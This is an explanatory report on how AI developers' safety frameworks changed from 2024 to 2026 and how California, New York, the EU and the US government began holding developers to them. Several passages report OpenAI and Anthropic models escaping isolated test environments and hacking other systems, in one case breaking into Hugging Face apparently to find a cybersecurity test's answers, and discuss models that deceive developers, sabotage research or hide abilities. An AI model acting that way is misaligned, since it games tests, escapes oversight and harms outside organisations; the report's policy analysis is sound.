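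Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the testing interval from three to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. This may be true, but a three-day delay hardly shows a need for three extra months. A separate rule still required testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the longer interval mattered mainly for improvements to a finished model, such as better prompts and tools.

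Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin. It could not reliably predict from a model's current test results how much more training would give it a dangerous ability, so it replaced the number with informal forecasts. Admitting this was better than claiming false precision. But without a margin larger than the fourfold testing interval, a model could reach a dangerous ability between two tests. Anthropic thought this risk was small as long as abilities improved smoothly, and accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

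The dispute over the placeholder tasks led to a much larger change in version 2.0, which required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of naming tests whose results would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that version 1.0 had at least tried to draw red lines, whereas the new policy depended on the personal judgement of the company's leaders. The commenter conceded that the old lines were already soft, because Anthropic could declare a test too cautious after a model had triggered it.

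This change partly corrected the policy and partly relaxed it. It rightly moved the burden of proof to Anthropic, and doubt now counted against the model. But outsiders could no longer say in advance what result would oblige Anthropic to act. This gave the public less to debate before a condition applied, and Christiano had valued RSPs largely because they allowed that debate.

Anthropic also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It relaxed the policy by changing self-replication from a threshold to a checkpoint. Reaching the old threshold would have required ASL-3, while reaching the checkpoint meant more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic made this change because it no longer thought the early abilities it had described in 2023 called for ASL-3, and it may have been right about the risk.

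Anthropic concluded from the year that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed better ways of tracking compliance. These goals are in tension, because a company with looser rules will report fewer shortfalls even if it behaves exactly as before. A shorter list in later years would therefore not by itself show that the company's conduct had improved. Still, the October 2024 list is unusually useful evidence, since outsiders could not see most of the shortfalls and critics learned of them because Anthropic published them.

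### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, removed a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before training a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic now promised only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new version did add a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards and left their description to a future update.

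*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, drew attention to the change after Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had a rigorous process for changing its commitments. Anthropic later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which were still missing.

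Anthropic said it made the change because thresholds do not naturally fall into neat levels, so finishing a whole level before starting the next added complexity. This is a fair point about how to organise the document, but it does not explain why the ASL-4 safeguards could wait. Engineers can't start building protections until someone specifies them, and they should not leave that work to the weeks before a model crosses a threshold.

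Lovely also complained that the main page listing the policy's versions did not mention the dropped promise, although the changelog inside the policy did. Lovely accepted that companies should update their frameworks but wanted them to distinguish clarifying a detail from abandoning a commitment, and to flag any change important enough to need the Trust's involvement.

### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4

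Anthropic first used ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, but had done somewhat better than earlier models on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and it expected to find faults that would take time to fix.

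Opus 4 performed clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. It also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed it was below the threshold.

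Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the activation as a proactive decision. The early preparation was voluntary, but by the time of the release, the policy required Anthropic to act as though Opus 4 had crossed the threshold because it could not rule that out. Anthropic could not have continued under ASL-2, though it could have used interim measures or held the model back.

The misuse safeguards centred on filters, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear. They block a narrow range of dangerous information. The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the filters at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic's advisers thought that an attacker would need help over many conversations, so the filters were aimed at universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past all of a model's protections,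 rather than at hiding every isolated fact. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for such techniques. These outsiders and other testers found a small number that might work, and Anthropic said it had identified effective fixes.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees needed a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access them, and the access expired automatically. Another control, which Anthropic called preliminary, limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because a model's weights are large, such a limit makes theft slower and easier to notice. At ten megabytes a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take about 28 hours. Security staff made up 5.2% of Anthropic's employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the policy had predicted.

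This is good evidence that a safety framework can change what a company builds. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original goal of RSPs was to force developers to work urgently on protections. At Anthropic, a written threshold and a forecast that the company would soon reach it seem to have had that effect. The case is much weaker evidence about pausing. Anthropic knew how to build the safeguards and declared them ready by the release date, so it did not have to choose between following its policy and releasing its product.

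### Which insiders the security standard had to stop

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Under version 2.1, ASL-3 had to protect against most theft by insiders, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Its definition of "sophisticated" was based only on access, not skill, and covered anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

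Anthropic gave a reason for the revision at each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it worried that many people would get an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It thought the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change that risk much. For a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it thought the main danger was that the model itself would sabotage the company, which does not require theft. On its website, Anthropic called the revision minor.

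The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the release in his running thread, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024). He welcomed the new protections but argued that safety policies are not supposed to work by "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. If it covered anyone who could work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff.

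If so, the exclusion would also weaken protection against outsiders. ASL-3 still had to stop organised criminals, who commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account. A company that is not secure against an employee may not be secure against someone using that employee's laptop. Greenblatt also noted that security-minded staff can judge their employer's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the new standard, finding that they could do it easily would no longer show that the company was breaking its rules.

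Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's reasoning about weapons, but noted that people might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and then spread it widely. He found the reasoning about AI research less convincing, because a stolen model that could do a junior researcher's work would help a hostile or less careful developer catch up. ASL-3 security would also have to be enough until a model reached the next threshold for AI research, when that model would be dramatically speeding up AI progress.

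The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic might have been breaking its policy before 14 May. Once it decided that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, it had to have the safeguards or an interim substitute in place, but its security may have met the new standard and not the old one. Greenblatt listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep, though outsiders could not tell whether any of them was true.

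Anthropic still had protections against the excluded insiders. Employees who can request access to the weights need a second person's approval, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against these insiders. But the exclusion meant that Anthropic could claim to meet ASL-3 without showing that those defences were good enough.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Greenblatt that when nobody understands a risk well in advance, a company will learn more as the risk approaches and may reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. Biased and unbiased companies would both sometimes do this, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. He thought voluntary policies were valuable mainly because they revealed how companies were thinking, and less because they bound anyone.

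Greenblatt answered that much of the point of publishing a policy is to let people criticise it before it matters, and that changing it at the last minute removes that chance. Greenblatt did not want to forbid late changes, but thought companies should treat weakening a policy just as it comes into use as somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested a public comment period, even a short one.

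Anthropic would have made a stronger case for the revision if it had explained what it had learned. Its published reasons described how the threats work in general, and it could have given them in October 2024 or March 2025. They may be correct, but they do not explain why the change came eight days before the release. The immediate danger was probably small, and Greenblatt did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal. The precedent matters more, because the next late revision might involve a much more dangerous model.

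### Clauses for careless competitors

Before 2026, developers also wrote rules for relaxing safeguards in response to rivals' actions. OpenAI added such a rule to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had one in a footnote, but the policy's list of notable changes since version 1.0 does not include it. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had broader wording.

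| Framework | When the developer may do less | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state is scaling AI recklessly | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival |
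| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three from 2025. OpenAI has to establish what a rival has already done, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI also has to judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic assumed in a footnote that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a situation, and gave this as the reason it might lower its safeguards.

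OpenAI's clause requires the company to stay more protective than its rival, so the least careful developer sets the minimum level of protection. If one company released a dangerous model with almost no protections, every competitor with the same clause could reduce its own protections to just above that level, as far as the other conditions allowed. Anthropic's footnote set no minimum, but it required the company to campaign for regulation, which might have restrained the careless rival directly.

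Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all relevant developers had similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The company was candid about the limits of acting alone, but this condition also makes the framework hard to violate, because some developer is likely to be doing less at any given time.

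### Should only added risk count?

All three clauses rest on the idea that a developer should ask how much danger its model adds to a world that already contains its rivals' models. Suppose a competitor has released a model without safeguards, creating a 2% chance each year of a biological catastrophe. A careful developer has an equally capable model, and releasing it without the required safeguards would raise the chance to 2.1%. Holding it back would leave the risk at 2%, which is still terrible, and would deprive people of any benefits the model could offer. The developer could therefore reasonably argue that its restraint achieves little.

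But other developers can make the same argument. If ten of them each add 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises from 2% to 3%, so together they increase the risk by half even though each was right that its own share was small. Each dangerous release also raises the baseline for a developer that compares its model with whatever is already available, which makes the comparison easier to pass next time, even when the earlier release was its own.

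Anthropic's 2025 policy partly guarded against this. For the lower weapons threshold, it compared what an attacker could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, so later AI models could not make a new one look harmless. But for the misuse safeguards, testers had to show that attackers could not consistently get help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". Read literally, those tools could include a rival's unguarded model. A careless release by another developer would then make ASL-3 easier to meet, even if Anthropic never used its competitor clause.

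The argument also depends on both models posing the same danger. It works best for misuse when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can already download them and nobody can take them back. It is weaker if the rival's model runs on the rival's own servers, since the rival could still add filters or withdraw the model, and a second unguarded model would make that fix useless. It hardly works for misalignment, because a competitor's badly protected model does not make a developer's own model any less likely to sabotage the developer's research or escape its control.

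Greenblatt raised a more basic objection while discussing the insider exclusion, arguing that an RSP was supposed to describe what would keep risk acceptable if every developer followed a similar policy. This was a reply to people who defend weak security on the grounds that other companies will build or publish equally powerful systems anyway. Anthropic itself wanted its approach to be "exportable" and hoped that others would copy it. A competitor clause works badly as a shared policy, because if every developer adopts it, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

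A developer should still take its rivals into account. If an equally capable model is freely available and cannot be withdrawn, the burden of strict misuse safeguards on another model may outweigh their benefit. The developer should then publish estimates of how much risk its model adds and how much risk AI now poses in total. The first is relevant to the company's own decision, and governments can use the second to judge whether they need to act. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall risk came closest to this, although it did not require a number.

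Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all signed the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for cases where competitors were reckless. They had promised to proceed only if the risks from their own models stayed below their thresholds, and a competitor's recklessness does not reduce those risks. A company could try to reconcile such an exception with the commitments by defining its thresholds in terms of added risk, which the Seoul text did not rule out, or by relying on the provision that let companies change their approach if they gave reasons. Either way, the promise not to develop a dangerous model would constrain a company least when its competitors were already being reckless.

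## 2025 and 2026: Laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

Nobody could fine a company for breaking the Seoul commitments. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, changed this for the largest developers. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required them to follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer whose safeguards are late can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The European Union's rules require more than an explanation. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

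### What SB 53 requires

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The casualty and damage thresholds are much lower than those for "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework.

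The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, which protections it applies when a model might be dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. But the law does not set the thresholds or decide which safeguards are good enough, so a framework can comply without ever calling for a pause.

Once the framework is public, the developer must comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, of outside evaluators' role and of the other steps it took to follow the framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

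SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but does not require an independent audit of whether a company follows its framework. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the state's Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and delaying a leading model by several months would probably cost far more. The fine alone is unlikely to be enough to make a company wait for its safeguards, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might do more damage.

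### Breaking a promise or withdrawing it

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need the state's permission. The law sets no standard for the justification and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, does not define "material modification".

In the invented timeline from the first section, the developer plans to release its model in month 6, but its misuse filters will not be ready until month 7. Releasing the model on time without the filters would violate the developer's framework and therefore the law. The developer could probably avoid the violation by first removing the filter requirement and publishing the new framework with its reasons for the change, but the public would face the same danger.

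Under SB 53, a developer can also release a model before explaining a change to its framework. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Had SB 53 been in force, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June, 22 days after the release, to publish the new text and its reasons. It might have argued that it did not have to explain the change at all, because it considered the change minor. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law gave California no power to make the company keep that commitment.

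This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one developer promises to delete a model's weights if it cannot secure them, as Anthropic did in 2024, and another promises to take "appropriate measures". If their security measures are late and both keep their models, the Attorney General has a simple case against the first developer but hardly any case against the second. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, even though the first tells the public much more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, had already criticized OpenAI's new framework as not much of a commitment because it rarely stated how much assurance its safeguards had to provide.

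Frameworks got weaker, but the law may not be the reason. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Some of this weakening came before the law. OpenAI, for example, added its competitor clause in April 2025, five months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53.

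Supporters of the law can reply that disclosure is useful even if it doesn't stop a company from changing its mind. SB 53 requires a company to publish material changes "clearly and conspicuously" and give a reason for them, which makes it harder to drop a promise as quietly as Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4. The ban on misleading statements applies even if the framework is vague. Customers, journalists and legislators can also see that a framework is vague and ask why.

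A developer could also use the law to make its own promises harder to withdraw. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer will update it, and the developer must comply with the framework. If a company's framework required a public comment period before any weakening, as Cotton-Barratt had suggested, skipping that period would violate the law. This seems a better answer to vague promises than disclosure alone, but it depends on companies choosing to restrict themselves.

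A stricter bill might not have become law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had crossed the warning levels on all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests.

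The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

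The complaint was not about OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it monitored conversations and could restrict suspicious accounts. Testers hired to attack the conversation monitor found six universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI decided that it could fix them without delaying the release.

The dispute was about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage all its other risks. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack,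 without human direction.

OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the condition explicit in a later version. It also told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, because the condition is missing from the column that tells OpenAI what to do. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since it makes sense to require a safeguard only when the danger it addresses can arise. Like the Midas Project, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. If a company explains what a rule means only when a model triggers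 it, outsiders have little chance of telling whether the company is clarifying the rule or revising it.

OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and saw it make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. This makes it harder to be confident that the model couldn't run a whole attack alone, though it does not prove that it could. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

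If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably did not have them. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time, and it conceded in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment. However, OpenAI thought the monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to be misaligned, so the immediate danger may have been small even if the company broke its rules.

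No official has publicly settled the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and California has apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary. The case shows that even a fairly specific rule can be hard to enforce if the company that wrote it can plausibly dispute what it meant.

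The issue came up again in July, when Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a newer model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, the rule about halting development at that level was no longer only voluntary.

### Accidents during testing

Calvin was responding to an accident that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except during tests designed to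 provoke such behaviour. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the state considered the attack to be below the reporting threshold.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a proposal for developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before release. But OpenAI made the request near the end of the legislative session, and had not said whether it would monitor its own models this way if the law stayed the same.

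On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General then sued OpenAI over the attack. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments while it tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

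No court has yet tested these allegations. If California wins, a developer's public statements about safety could have legal consequences even when they are not in its framework. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than the maximum under SB 53. It also seeks court orders to stop the alleged practices, which could matter more to OpenAI than the money. The penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

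New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk highlights one difference, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes another, a new state office that will have the power to write detailed rules. The office might help with vague frameworks if it uses this power to ask for more precise ones.

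### The European requirement to decide

The European Union regulates the most capable models through its AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to meet the act's safety and security requirements. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must specify in advance how they will judge whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. They must then make that judgement and use it to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model.

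Developers may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model, keeping it off the market or recalling it. It must then reassess the risks before going ahead. Late safeguards are therefore a reason to stop or restrict a model unless the developer can show that the risks are acceptable without them.

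A developer still writes its own test of acceptable risk, so it could try to loosen the test when safeguards are late. The main difference from California is that the remaining risk must still be acceptable, even if the developer explains the change. A regulator can also examine the developer's reasoning.

The European Commission enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a global turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. A fine that large could affect whether a company releases a model, and losing access to the European market might be worse.

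The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European law has a gap similar to California's, and the code's rule on development will be hardest to enforce before a model reaches the market.

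### When the government decides

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. A Lawfare article from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

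Government control removes one weakness of company frameworks, because the officials who decide do not depend on revenue from the model. A company also cannot avoid a government restriction by rewriting its own policy. But a developer can prepare safeguards in advance only if it knows what the government will require, and outsiders need the same information to judge whether a decision was about safety. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

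## February to July 2026: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite. The previous version opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. By July, it had revised the policy four more times.

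### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Earlier versions used one list of thresholds and safeguards both to describe what it would take to keep AI safe and to state what Anthropic promised to do. Version 3.0 separates these in a table. For each dangerous capability, one column gives the plan Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. Another gives its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

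The two columns are close together for the lowest weapons threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects these to meet the industry standard. The columns are much further apart for a model that could help a well-supported team develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, along with policy proposals for governments. It recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak or steal such a model, which would probably require level 4 of RAND's five security levels.

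Suppose the hypothetical developer from the first section has a model of this second kind, and its level 4 security will be three months late. Under version 3.0, the developer could release the model on time with ASL-3 protections and describe the gap in its next risk report.

Anthropic also stopped defining future AI Safety Levels and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of threats. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and guessed that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic added the threat that an AI model with wide access inside a company or government might sabotage that organization's work, for example by tampering with the training of later models.

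Anthropic also dropped the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, just as its models were approaching it. Two weeks earlier, the company had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The public lost little information, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

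Anthropic kept much of the policy's internal governance. It still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check that it has followed its procedures. The board must still approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic now addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If that is the document California's SB 53 requires it to follow, breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP may not violate the law.

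Version 3.0 added three things to make up for the weaker commitments.

**A Frontier Safety Roadmap** lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to get better at finding jailbreaks internally than all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

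Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If it believes the industry-wide risk is high and defends its decision partly by pointing to its rivals' models, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This procedure replaces the competitor clause in earlier versions of the policy.

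For an **external review**, Anthropic gives outside experts a nearly complete copy of a risk report and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. But the policy requires a review only if a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk.

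Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended the review's late start in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that a reviewer could criticise Anthropic based on secrets the company couldn't discuss in public, and that suitable reviewers were hard to find because many employees had friends in AI safety organisations or might donate to them. He still thought the review should ideally start somewhat earlier, and partly blamed a lack of time.

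### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors. There, a "highly capable" model is one that has passed the automated research threshold, which in February was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
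| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay its own highly capable models as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
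| Several companies are close together and at least one lacks a strong safety argument | None |

The last row follows from the appendix but does not appear in it. It describes what is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a promise to delay would harm Anthropic most.

The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap. If a model could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, neither promise to delay would apply to it, however far ahead Anthropic was.

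The burden of proof has also changed. Since 2024, Anthropic had needed to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so doubt favoured stronger safeguards. Doubt now favours going ahead, because the promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors. Some doubt will usually remain, since companies reveal little about unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

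Karnofsky thought that these commitments mainly signalled Anthropic's intentions and that both their benefits and their drawbacks were "pretty low". He opposed a stricter rule that would have required Anthropic to pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking some precaution. He thought this rule could force a very damaging pause that nobody believed was a good idea.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless, and now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors are careful or far behind. They also point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments in its own column of the table. For example, if someone found a lasting way around the ASL-3 filters, Anthropic would be breaking its promise to maintain them, but the policy does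 not require it to withdraw the model.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company would add safeguards and the evidence of danger would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

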